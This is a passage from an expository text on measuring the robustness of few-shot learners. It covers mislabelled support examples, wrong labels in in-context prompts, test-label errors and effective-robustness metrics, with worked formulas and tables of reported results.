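A mislabeled image that is twice as far away pulls twice as hard on the mean but no harder on the median. The median has no direct formula, so a program starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

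*Similarity weighting* keeps an average but gives less weight to examples that look out of place. For each example, the learner calculates its average similarity $a_i$ to the other examples with the same label, then sets

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(a_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/T)}, \qquad p = \sum_i w_i f(x_i)$$

A very large *T* gives the ordinary mean, and a very small one picks the single most typical example. Liang and colleagues tried three measures of similarity. For cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, they set *T* to 0.2. Suppose images of the same class have a similarity of 0.6 and images of different classes 0.2 (invented figures). If one image in five is mislabeled, it gets 5% of the weight instead of 20%. Two mislabeled images from different classes together get 20% instead of 40%, but two from the same class get 29%, because their similarity to each other raises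 their weights.

The third approach learns how to combine the examples. TraNFS is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It processes all 25 support images together, with a marker for each image's label and an empty slot for each class. Its output in each slot becomes the prototype for that class. Liang and colleagues trained it on episodes in which 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels were wrong. They trained it to classify query images correctly, produce prototypes close to those from correct examples alone, and identify the mislabelled images.

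The table shows accuracy on MiniImageNet. For the last column, Liang and colleagues removed the mislabeled images before taking the mean, which a real user could not do. *Outliers* are images from classes outside the task.

| Labels (accuracy in %) | Mean | Median | Cosine weighting | TraNFS | Wrong images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% symmetric | 62.4 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 65.1 | 66.1 |
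| 40% symmetric | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.4 | 56.7 | 62.6 |
| 60% symmetric | 38.3 | 39.3 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 56.9 |
| 40% paired | 47.8 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| 40% outliers | 57.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 62.6 |

With 40% symmetric noise, accuracy with the ordinary mean falls by about 17 points. It still falls by 5.6 points if the two wrong images are removed, because the learner has only three examples left, so the other 11 points come from the wrong images' effect on the mean. TraNFS recovers almost half of those 11 points. The median and the similarity weights recover about one point or less, much less than the invented similarities above would suggest. One possible reason is that the image network was small and simple, so its representations of images from the same class may not have been much more similar than those of images from different classes.

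TraNFS had the advantage of being trained on wrong labels. Liang and colleagues also trained the mean and median learners on wrong labels, but this barely helped. At 40% symmetric noise, the mean learner's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 51.7%.

All these results come from relatively favourable conditions. Liang and colleagues required the correct class to remain the largest group under each label, so at 60% symmetric noise the three wrong images come from three different classes. Flipping labels independently would sometimes put three wrong images from one class under the same label, and no averaging method could then identify the correct class from the five images alone.

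Wrong labels can also change which learner scores highest. With correct labels, a linear classifier scored 66.7% and Matching Networks, which compares each query image with the individual support images, scored 62.2%. At 60% symmetric noise, Matching Networks scored slightly higher, at 34.7% to the linear classifier's 34.0%. That difference is larger than the confidence intervals, and the same reversal occurred on TieredImageNet.

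Learners that train on the support set have no class average to replace, but researchers can change the *loss*, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Pan and colleagues adapted CLIP by learning part of its text prompt. As they added wrong labels to a set of object photographs, accuracy fell sharply with the usual cross-entropy loss but hardly changed with mean absolute error. If the model gives the labelled class a probability *s*, the two losses are

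$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log s \qquad \ell_{\text{MAE}} = 2(1-s)$$

The gradient of mean absolute error with respect to the labelled class's raw score is 2*s* times that of cross-entropy, where *s* is the probability CLIP assigns to that class. A wrong label with a probability of 1% produces only 2% of the gradient it would with cross-entropy. The method relies on CLIP already being roughly right, since a correct label with an equally low probability has just as little influence. Pan and colleagues therefore use cross-entropy for examples whose labels look correct and mean absolute error for the rest.

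### Wrong labels in a prompt

With in-context learning, the effect of wrong labels depends heavily on the task. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, tested language models on small symbolic tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item of a list. They mainly used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, with 15 demonstrations in the prompt. Accuracy stayed about the same until six of the 15 demonstrations (40%) were wrong, and then fell quickly.

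To explain the accuracy results, Jiang and colleagues examined the model's internal vectors just before it answers. They compared how much these vectors varied within one task with how far apart they were for different tasks. Up to 40% noise, the variation within tasks was smaller than the distance between tasks in at least one layer, so the model could still tell the tasks apart. This explanation fits the results, but so does the simpler one that most demonstrations still followed the same rule.

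In these tasks, the model can find out what to do only from the demonstrations. Depending on what they show, the right answer after the letter "c" could be "d", "b" or "C". In a sentiment prompt, the words "positive" and "negative" already suggest the task. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that even random labels barely reduced the accuracy of in-context learning. The 40% threshold therefore should not be treated as a general limit.

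The words used as labels can matter more than how many labels are wrong. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters to name the animal that fits a description, such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. With four animals to choose from, eight identical labels reduced accuracy to 0% in all three models tested, while random labels left it at about 45% to 73%.

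A noise rate cannot capture this difference. Suppose a prompt contains two descriptions of each of the four animals. Labelling them all "cat" makes six of the eight labels wrong, and so does labelling them at random, on average. But the random labels still show the model most of the possible answers. When Liu used nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex" as labels, the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42% to 67% on the nonsense words. The models seemed to treat the labels in the prompt as a list of permitted answers.

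Liu's figures show larger losses than ordinary accuracy would, because they count only items whose answer differs from the repeated label. A model that always answers "cat" scores 0% on dogs but 50% on a balanced test of cats and dogs. In Liu's results, the largest model, Qwen3-8B, also had the largest loss, mostly because it started with higher accuracy. Five of the six models fell to 0% or 1%, so each lost nearly all the accuracy it had with balanced labels. The main experiments used small test sets and models without instruction tuning. In one instruction-tuned Llama model, using the normal chat format reduced the loss to 18 points.

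Demonstrations can also lower accuracy when every label is correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, took sentences from film reviews, reversed their sentiment with small edits and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say" became "I can't say" in a sentence praising a film, and the label changed from positive to negative. With 32 edited demonstrations instead of the originals, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

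The edited demonstrations may have led the smaller models to expect reversed sentiment in ordinary sentences too. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the edited reviews with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east", accuracy fell only slightly, so the loss did not come just from having fewer useful examples. Editing the text and keeping the old label also makes the label wrong, but some of the resulting loss may come from the new text, so a researcher who wants to measure the effect of wrong labels should change only the labels.

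The position of a bad demonstration also matters, but its effect varies by model. Jiang and colleagues found that errors late in the prompt did more damage, because correct demonstrations after an early error partly made up for it. In Liu's animal task, one correct "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first. Qiu and colleagues found the same tendency in Llama-2-7B. When 28 of the 32 demonstrations were edited, the model scored 58.1% with the edited ones last and 70.1% with them first. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 92.8% with them last and 85.2% with them first. An experiment that always puts the wrong labels in the same place could rank these two models differently from one that draws the positions at random.

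Whether a learner should ignore wrong labels is also debatable. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger language models were better at learning a new label mapping from the prompt. If a researcher swaps every "positive" and "negative" label in the demonstrations, a model that follows them perfectly will score 0% against the original labels. That is a failure if the swapped labels were mistakes, but a success if the user wanted the labels reversed. The model may be unable to tell from the prompt which is the case.

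In earlier experiments with numerical labels, as in tests with typos, equal noise levels did not mean equal amounts of error. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict numbers from examples in the prompt. They estimated that the models could tolerate a noise level of 0.45 when random amounts were added to the labels, and 0.23 when the labels were multiplied by random factors. But a typical label was about 4.5 in size, so a factor that varies by 0.23 changes it by about 1. The models therefore tolerated larger errors when the labels were multiplied than when random amounts were added.

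Cheng and colleagues also found that training on noisy labels made the models more robust to large errors in the prompt. Robustness may also be improved without more training. In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan (2025) report that adjusting how sharply GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B focus on parts of the prompt helped them answer questions better when the demonstrations were noisy.

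### Wrong labels in the test set

Even standard test sets contain wrong labels. Liang and colleagues point out that ImageNet, the source of both their image collections, includes some mislabelled images. So the support and query sets in their "all correct" experiments probably both contain a few wrong labels.

Suppose a share *e* of the test labels is wrong, in a task with *C* classes. Each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, and the errors have nothing to do with the learner's answers. If the learner's true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy is on average

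$$m(a) = a(1-e) + (1-a)\frac{e}{C-1}$$

The first term counts correct answers on items with correct labels. The second counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. The measured robustness drop is then

$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{noisy}}) = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{noisy}})\left(1 - \frac{eC}{C-1}\right)$$

With two classes and 5% wrong labels, the last factor is 0.9, so a true drop of 10 points appears as 9 points. With five classes, it appears as about 9.4 points. In the original sentiment example, accuracy fell from 90% to 78%. With 5% wrong test labels, the researcher would measure a fall from 86% to 75.2%, which is 10.8 points instead of 12.

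The factor is the same for every learner tested on the same data, so these errors do not change which learner has the smaller drop on average, but they make differences harder to detect. With two classes and 5% wrong labels, a researcher needs about 23% more test items to measure the drop with the same relative precision.

The formula no longer applies if the errors cluster on certain items. In the sentiment example, typos changed 30 of the 200 answers from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Ten of the 200 labels are wrong at a 5% error rate, and the measured drop depends on where they are:

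| Location of the ten wrong labels | Measured drop |
|---|---|
| Spread at random | 10.8 points on average |
| Only on reviews whose answer stays the same | 12 points |
| All on reviews that change from right to wrong | 2 points |
| Six on the reviews that change from wrong to right, four on reviews whose answer stays the same | 18 points |

A wrong label on a two-class item reverses its contribution to the measured drop in accuracy. If typos make the model misclassify a mislabelled review that it had classified correctly, the researcher counts the change as an improvement.

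Label errors probably cluster on hard items. A review such as "not bad, I suppose" is hard for people to label, and a single typo may change the learner's answer. If most wrong labels are on borderline reviews where typos change the learner's answer from right to wrong, the measured drop will be smaller than the formula predicts. But some reviews are so hard that the learner gets them wrong with or without typos, and wrong labels on those do not affect the drop.

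The drop can also look too large. Suppose the same people labelled the support set and the test set and marked sarcastic praise as positive in both. The learner may copy this mistake and get credit for it on clean reviews. If typos then lead it to classify the sarcastic reviews as negative, the researcher counts its correct answers as new errors.

A researcher can correct the measured drop without checking the whole test set. If the learner gives the same answer to the clean and noisy versions of a review, both answers get the same mark, whether or not the label is right. Only the 36 reviews whose answers changed can affect the drop, so the researcher can ask someone to relabel those from the clean text, without seeing the learner's answers. Another learner or another draw of typos will change the answers to different reviews, and those labels need checking too.

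## Turning clean and noisy scores into a robustness measure

The robustness ranking of two learners can depend on how a researcher combines their clean and noisy accuracies. Suppose, using invented figures, that learner A's accuracy on the sentiment task falls from 90% on clean reviews to 72% on noisy ones, while learner B's falls from 70% to 58%. In the table, *C* is clean accuracy, *N* is noisy accuracy and *g* is the accuracy of random guessing, here 50%. *J* is the share of reviews that a learner labels correctly in both the clean and noisy versions.

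| Measure | Formula | Learner A | Learner B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy accuracy | $N$ | 72% | 58% | A |
| Absolute drop | $C-N$ | 18 points | 12 points | B |
| Relative drop | $(C-N)/C$ | 20% | 17% | B |
| Drop after subtracting chance | $(C-N)/(C-g)$ | 45% | 60% | A |
| Robust accuracy, all items | $J$ | 62% to 72% | 28% to 58% | A |
| Robust accuracy, initially correct items | $J/C$ | 69% to 80% | 40% to 83% | Unclear |

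A is the better choice for noisy reviews because it gets more of them right. But accuracy on noisy reviews does not isolate the effect of the noise, because A was also better on clean reviews.

The last two rows are ranges because *C* and *N* do not determine *J*, the share of reviews a learner gets right both times. *J* is at most the smaller of the two accuracies and at least $C+N-1$. The robust accuracy that Zhuo and colleagues reported for Codex is $J/C$. This ratio excludes every review the learner got wrong at the start, so a weak learner that succeeds only on the easiest reviews can still score well. A weak learner always scores low on *J* itself, because *J* can't exceed noisy accuracy.

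### Learners near chance

Subtracting chance reverses the ranking. A started 40 points above chance and lost 18, so it keeps 55% of its above-chance accuracy. B started only 20 points above chance and lost 12, so it keeps 40%.

The formula follows from a simple model of noise. Suppose noise makes a share *s* of the reviews unreadable, the learner guesses on those, and its accuracy on the rest stays the same. Then

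$$N = (1-s)\,C + s\,g \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{C-N}{C-g}$$

Under these assumptions, the noise ruined 45% of the reviews for A and 60% for B. The effects of real typos are less clear-cut, but we can see from this model why the absolute drop in accuracy is misleading when clean accuracies differ.

Few-shot learners are especially prone to this problem because their accuracy often starts near chance and rises as they get more examples. If noise ruins 45% of the reviews for a 1-shot learner with 60% clean accuracy, its accuracy falls by 4.5 points. With the same noise, the accuracy of a 10-shot learner that scores 90% on clean reviews falls by 18 points. The extra examples seem to have made the learner four times as fragile, although the noise ruined the same share of reviews both times.

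When guessing almost never succeeds, as in writing a database query, the relative drop and the chance-adjusted drop are nearly the same. The absolute drop can still rank datasets differently. When Zhuo and colleagues paraphrased the questions for Codex without giving it any examples, accuracy fell by 25 points on GeoQuery and 7 on Scholar, but the relative drop was smaller on GeoQuery (44%) than on Scholar (57%).

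However, the chance-adjusted drop becomes erratic when clean accuracy is close to chance. With 200 test reviews, a clean accuracy of 54% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, nearly as large as the four-point margin over guessing. A researcher should therefore average the clean and noisy accuracies over many support sets before dividing, instead of averaging the ratios. Publishing both accuracies also lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

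### Effective and relative robustness

Another approach is to compare a learner with other models that have the same ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* after finding that many apparent gains in robustness came from higher ordinary accuracy. Their measure, *effective robustness*, is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

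To make the prediction, a researcher tests a set of reference models on both ordinary and shifted data. The points usually lie closer to a straight line after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% is as large as one from 50% to 68%. The researcher fits a line to the reference models, with slope *w* and intercept *b*, and converts its prediction back into an accuracy:

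$$\mathrm{logit}(N) \approx w\,\mathrm{logit}(C) + b \qquad\qquad \beta(C) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,\mathrm{logit}(C)+b)}}$$

Here *N* is accuracy on the shifted data. Effective robustness is the difference between the learner's actual and predicted accuracy:

$$\rho = N - \beta(C)$$

A learner on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even if its accuracy drops a lot. A positive value means the learner does better on shifted data than a typical reference model with the same ordinary accuracy.

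Taori and colleagues also define *relative robustness*, which is unrelated to the relative drop. It is the change in shifted accuracy when a researcher applies an intervention, such as a new training method, to a model:

$$\tau = N_{\text{with}} - N_{\text{without}}$$

They argue that a useful intervention should improve both measures. An intervention that lowers both ordinary and shifted accuracy can still raise effective robustness if shifted accuracy falls by less than the line predicts. This happened with models trained on images altered to mislead them. On a test of similar video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the training lowered the shifted accuracy of ResNet-50 models by 8.5 points on average.

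By contrast, an intervention can raise both accuracies and move the model along the line. Giving a few-shot learner more labels may do this. The learner would then be more accurate on shifted data, but no more robust than its higher ordinary accuracy would suggest.

Relative robustness also depends on which model without the intervention is used as the baseline. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023), averaging the weights of several fine-tuned CLIP models raised accuracy on shifted tissue images by 4.5 points compared with one pretrained model but lowered it by 0.8 points compared with another.

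### What moves the line

Effective robustness also depends on which reference models a researcher chooses. In the invented example below, one researcher uses two reference models trained on small datasets, and another uses two trained on larger ones. Both sets include the model with 75% ordinary accuracy. Learner A has 90% ordinary accuracy and 72% shifted accuracy, as before.

| Reference models (ordinary → shifted accuracy) | Slope | Intercept | Prediction for A | A's effective robustness |
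|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 55%, 75% → 60% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 67.5% | +4.5 points |
| 75% → 60%, 95% → 85% | 0.72 | −0.39 | 76.8% | −4.8 points |

Learner A is more robust than the first line predicts and less robust than the second predicts. The first researcher also has to extend the line well beyond the most accurate reference model, which makes the prediction less reliable. The choice of scale matters less here. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution, and using it here would change either result by less than a point.

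Training-set size does not always change how accuracy on shifted data relates to ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues trained image models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and the models' effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stayed the same. But 1/32 of ImageNet is still about 40 images per class, far more than a few-shot learner gets.

Language models behaved differently in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which tested more than 350 models. The reference line came from models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the shifted data came from 15 other question sets. In-context learners were well above the line. For GPT models fine-tuned with prompts, increasing the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered effective robustness. Effective robustness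 also falls when shifted accuracy improves by less than the gain on SQuAD predicts, so the extra examples did not necessarily make these models worse on the other question sets.

The advantage of few-shot training may also depend on the task. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained models on subsets of different sizes. They interpolated between the results, rather than fitting a single line, to compare performance on shifted data at equal performance on ordinary data. With few examples, prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust on average than standard fine-tuning. This advantage disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment, and it was absent from the start on one of the inference test sets. Models prompted without any examples might look robust next to conventionally fine-tuned models, but they were on or below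 the curve for prompt-based fine-tuning and so had no advantage over models trained that way.

Matching learners on ordinary performance can mean giving one 20 labels and another 200. This is a drawback for few-shot evaluation, because someone who has only 20 labels needs to compare both learners with 20.

The length of training can have a similar effect. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained on large datasets showed effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the end. A researcher who stops early may therefore measure an advantage that longer training would have removed.

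The choice of test set for ordinary accuracy can also reverse which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. Each group looked more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on the other group's dataset. A model tends to score lower on an ordinary test that does not match its training data, which lowers its predicted accuracy on shifted data and makes it look more robust.

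Shi and colleagues instead predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests, one for each training dataset:

$$\mathrm{logit}(N) \approx w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(C_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(C_2) + b$$

For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, this changed effective robustness on sketches from +38.9 points to −1.3. The original line also fit the sketch results poorly. It accounted for only 28% of the variation in accuracy, while the two-test version accounted for 94%.

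The two-test version measures something narrower, however. If broad training data makes a model robust, subtracting the effect of its accuracy on similar broad data may remove part of the benefit the researcher wanted to measure. The two-test version also requires knowing what each model trained on, which is impossible for many commercial models. The same mismatch could explain part of the advantage Awadalla and colleagues found for in-context learners, because the in-context learners had seen few or no SQuAD examples while the reference models had trained on all of them.

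A straight line can also fail near chance. A learner that guesses on a balanced two-class task scores 50% on both ordinary and shifted data, so it should have an effective robustness of zero. This requires an intercept of zero. The line that Singh and colleagues fitted for two-class tissue images has an intercept of 0.665 and predicts about 66% shifted accuracy for a guesser. CLIP without any examples was close to guessing on both tests and received an effective robustness of −14.6 points, although it had almost no accuracy to lose. (They print the logit as ln(1/(1−*x*)), but their results match the standard formula.)

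### Does robustness follow from task performance?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue roughly that robustness rises automatically with accuracy, which would give researchers less reason to measure it separately. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. Each item appeared in 24 versions, which combined two phrasings, two or four demonstrations, two temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words) and three noise conditions: no noise, replaced spaces, and random strings around the prompt.

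Their main measure is *output consistency*, the share of items on which a model gives the same answer in all 24 versions:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{all 24 answers to item } i \text{ agree}\big]$$

Consistency rose by 1.05 points for every point of accuracy, and accuracy accounted for 92.4% of its variation across models and datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust as they master a task, and that measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis.

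They compare this result with a random baseline in which every answer has the same chance of being correct. For a model with accuracy *a*, the chance of 24 correct answers in a row is $a^{24}$. That is 48% for an accuracy of 97%, 8% for 90% and less than 1% for 80%. The paper's 80% threshold is the accuracy below which this baseline is practically zero, not the accuracy at which models become robust. The threshold also depends on the number of versions, since with five versions instead of 24, the baseline at 80% accuracy would be 33%.

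The models were far more consistent than the baseline, but the baseline treats every item as equally hard. On a real test, a model gets some items right almost every time and is unsure about others. Suppose it always answers a share *q* of the items correctly and guesses afresh among *K* options on the rest. It will almost never make the same guess 24 times, so its consistency is about *q*. Its accuracy is $a = q + (1-q)/K$, which gives

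$$\text{consistency} \approx q = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

In this calculation, consistency rises linearly with accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a model with 88% accuracy would be about 76% consistent. Llama 4 Scout had 88% accuracy on BoolQ, and its reported lead over the baseline implies a consistency of about 75%. Yet the calculation gives prompt changes no effect, since the guesses would vary just as much if the model received the same prompt 24 times. A strong correlation between accuracy and consistency, and a large lead over the baseline, therefore do not by themselves show that prompt changes do less harm on easier tasks.

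At the top of the scale, the relationship holds partly by definition. A model with 100% accuracy must give the same answer in every version, because all its answers are correct.

A model with low accuracy can still score high on consistency. For example, a model that always chooses option A on a balanced four-option test is 25% accurate and 100% consistent. The baseline counts only consistent answers that are correct, so it is nearly zero for this model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that consistent failure is not necessarily robust, and they report a similar pattern when they count only consistent successes. But that count is by construction even more closely linked to accuracy, since the share of items a model always gets right cannot exceed its accuracy.

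The second source of evidence, a benchmark of questions about tables, has the same problem. It measures robustness by how little a model's score on each item changes, so a model that always scores zero counts as perfectly robust. On a set of financial questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness score (63%).

Some differences that the measure does not explain count against the paper's conclusion. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller one on only 56%. On film reviews, all nine models scored between 95% and 97%, while their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would miss these differences. The study excludes adversarial attacks, changes in meaning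 and closed models. Few-shot learners also often score well below the accuracy at which robustness should emerge, according to the paper.

A control experiment could show how much of the inconsistency comes from the prompts. Both temperatures in the study allow random variation, and each model answered each version only once, so its answers might have changed even if the prompt had not. Running one unchanged prompt 24 times at each temperature would measure that variation, and any additional inconsistency across the 24 versions would come from the prompt changes.

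## Testing on shifted and adversarial data

Learners also encounter data from new sources, such as another hospital's scans, and *adversarial* examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Singh and colleagues found that robustness gained with plenty of labels can disappear when labels are scarce. Studies of language models have found conflicting results on whether learning from few examples makes a model more or less robust.

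### Small training sets with thousands of images

Singh and colleagues compared image models trained on small and large amounts of data, then tested them on images from other sources. They call the small training sets "low-shot", but even the smallest contains 1,000 images.

| | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise 1,000 kinds of object | Recognise 182 animal species | Find tumours in tissue images |
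| Shifted test images | Sketches, artworks, new photographs, unusual viewpoints, images that an older model misclassified | Other wildlife cameras | Other hospitals |
| Extreme low-shot | 1,000 images | 1,370 | 3,000 |
| Moderate low-shot | 5,000 | 12,973 | 15,000 |
| High low-shot | About 13,000 | 25,931 | 30,000 |
| Full training set | 1.28 million | 129,809 | 302,436 |
| Images for choosing settings | About 50,000 | 7,314 | 33,560 |

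The smallest ImageNet set has one image per class (1-shot), while the smallest Camelyon set has 1,500 per class. The iWildCam sets are unbalanced, and the smallest has between one and 480 images per species.

For seven of the nine small training sets, Singh and colleagues used more labelled images to choose settings than to train the model. In the extreme ImageNet case, they had about 50 validation images for every training image. Perez and colleagues would call this tuned few-shot learning. A researcher with only 1,000 labelled images could not choose settings this way and might get worse results.

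Most of the models had been pretrained on ImageNet, some of them, including MSN and DINO, without labels. For the small training sets, Singh and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a classifier on top. They tried three classifiers and picked one for each dataset, mainly by its ordinary accuracy. On iWildCam, this criterion favoured logistic regression over a classifier that compares images with class averages, because logistic regression was 2.1 points more accurate on familiar cameras, even though it was 0.7 points less accurate on new ones.

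No pretrained model was best on every test. Averaged over the three small training sets, CLIP with a trained classifier scored 27.5% on the shifted ImageNet tests, ahead of MSN (22.8%) and DINO (22.0%). On tissue images from other hospitals, DINO scored 84.3% and CLIP 77.3%, although CLIP was pretrained on about 400 million captioned images.

Singh and colleagues then tested several methods, which they call interventions, for making models more robust:

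- LP-FT trains a new classification layer first and then the whole network.
- WiSE-FT averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.
- Model Soups averages the weights of several models fine-tuned with different settings.
- RobustViT trains a model to rely on the object in an image instead of the background.

They applied these interventions to MSN and, except for RobustViT, to CLIP. They also tested CLIP without further training. An intervention succeeds if its accuracy on shifted data is both higher than its ordinary accuracy predicts (effective robustness) and higher than that of the reference model, MSN (relative robustness).

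### Which gains carried over

Singh and colleagues conclude that robustness with full training data may not carry over to small training sets on datasets other than ImageNet. The table lists the ten successes with full data in their results and shows how many of the three smaller settings each was repeated in.

| Dataset | Succeeded with full data | Smaller settings in which it also succeeded |
|---|---|---|
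| ImageNet | RobustViT with MSN | 3 of 3 |
| ImageNet | CLIP with LP-FT, WiSE-FT, Model Soups or no training | 3 of 3 for each |
| iWildCam | WiSE-FT with CLIP | 3 of 3 |
| Camelyon | WiSE-FT with CLIP | 3 of 3 |
| Camelyon | WiSE-FT with MSN | 2 of 3 |
| Camelyon | Model Soups with CLIP | 1 of 3 |
| Camelyon | LP-FT with CLIP | 0 or 1 of 3, depending on the run |

Seven of the ten successes carried over completely, and the other three were all on Camelyon. On iWildCam, most interventions had already failed with full data, so they had no gain to lose. On ImageNet, WiSE-FT and Model Soups showed the opposite pattern with MSN, failing with all the training data but succeeding in all three smaller settings.

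Camelyon may be unusual because the reference model needed so few labels. MSN scored 79.1% on images from other hospitals after training on 3,000 images and 80.1% after training on all 302,436. An intervention with 3,000 images therefore had to beat almost the same score as one with the full set. On ImageNet, the reference model's accuracy on shifted data rose from 18.7% with 1,000 images to 46.6% with the full set, so interventions could succeed much more easily in the smaller settings.

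On iWildCam and Camelyon, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the whole reference network on the full training set but trained only a classifier on the smaller sets, so part of the difference between the full and small settings could come from the method of adaptation rather than the amount of data.

### Why WiSE-FT with CLIP was the exception

WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only intervention that succeeded on all three datasets at every training size. If $\theta_0$ is the list of CLIP's original weights and $\theta_1$ the list after fine-tuning, WiSE-FT uses

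$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Singh and colleagues normally set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

On ImageNet, CLIP had most of its robustness before fine-tuning. It scored 57.4% on the shifted tests without any training images. Fine-tuning with WiSE-FT on up to 13,000 labelled images raised this to between 57.9% and 58.4% in the three small-data settings, a gain of at most about one point. The same images raised MSN's shifted accuracy considerably.

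On Camelyon, Singh and colleagues tried WiSE-FT with $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1. They chose 1, which uses the fine-tuned model alone and gave the highest ordinary accuracy. Over the small training sets, this model averaged 87.7% on images from other hospitals, compared with 60.0% for the equal average of its weights and those of CLIP without training. Averaging lowered accuracy because CLIP without training was close to guessing on tissue images. The chosen model differed from LP-FT mainly in the classification layer it had at the start of fine-tuning. WiSE-FT built this layer from text descriptions of normal and tumour tissue, while LP-FT started it with random values and trained it separately first.

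The best evidence for averaging comes from iWildCam, where $\alpha$ was 0.5. With 12,973 training images, WiSE-FT and LP-FT gave CLIP nearly the same accuracy on familiar cameras (31.8% and 32.6%). On new cameras, WiSE-FT scored 31.6% and LP-FT 23.9%. This gap is several times the spread between runs, and measuring it doesn't require a fitted line because the accuracies on familiar cameras are so close. But the two methods started from different classification layers, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

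### How far the Camelyon results can be trusted

Effective robustness is a weak measure on Camelyon because ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy poorly there. The fitted line accounts for only half the variation in shifted accuracy between models ($R^2 = 0.50$), with an average error of 3.44 points. With full training data, WiSE-FT with CLIP beat the line's prediction by 2.85 points, which is less than the average error.

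Comparing those two numbers is a little harsh on WiSE-FT, because errors measured in points shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. The logit scale used to fit the line avoids this problem. If *d* is the standard deviation of the reference models around the line, the distance of a new model from the line is

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(N) - \big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(C)+b\big)}{d}$$

For WiSE-FT with full data, ordinary accuracy *C* is 99.47% and shifted accuracy *N* is 94.27%, which gives *z* = 1.6. Singh and colleagues count *z* above 1 as significant if the intervention also beats the reference model. This is a lenient threshold, since about 16% of ordinary models would exceed it if their distances followed a normal distribution. In the three settings with fewer labels, *z* is about 2, so the evidence for WiSE-FT is stronger there.

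Relative robustness does not use the fitted line, and Singh and colleagues recommend giving it priority on Camelyon. But it depends on the scores of individual training runs, which can vary widely. Singh and colleagues ran the CLIP interventions twice on iWildCam and Camelyon. LP-FT with 3,000 tissue images averaged 80.8% on images from other hospitals, with a standard deviation of 6.59 points. One run scored 74.2%, so the other must have scored 87.4%. The first score is below both the reference model and the fitted line, and the second is above both, so a researcher who trained the model once could have reported either a failure or a clear success.

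The two LP-FT runs still differed widely even with all 302,436 training images, scoring about 91.4% and 84.1%. The first score is 0.4 points above the line's prediction, and the second is about six points below it. The table lists LP-FT with full data as one of ten successes, but it would have been a failure if the other run had been reported.

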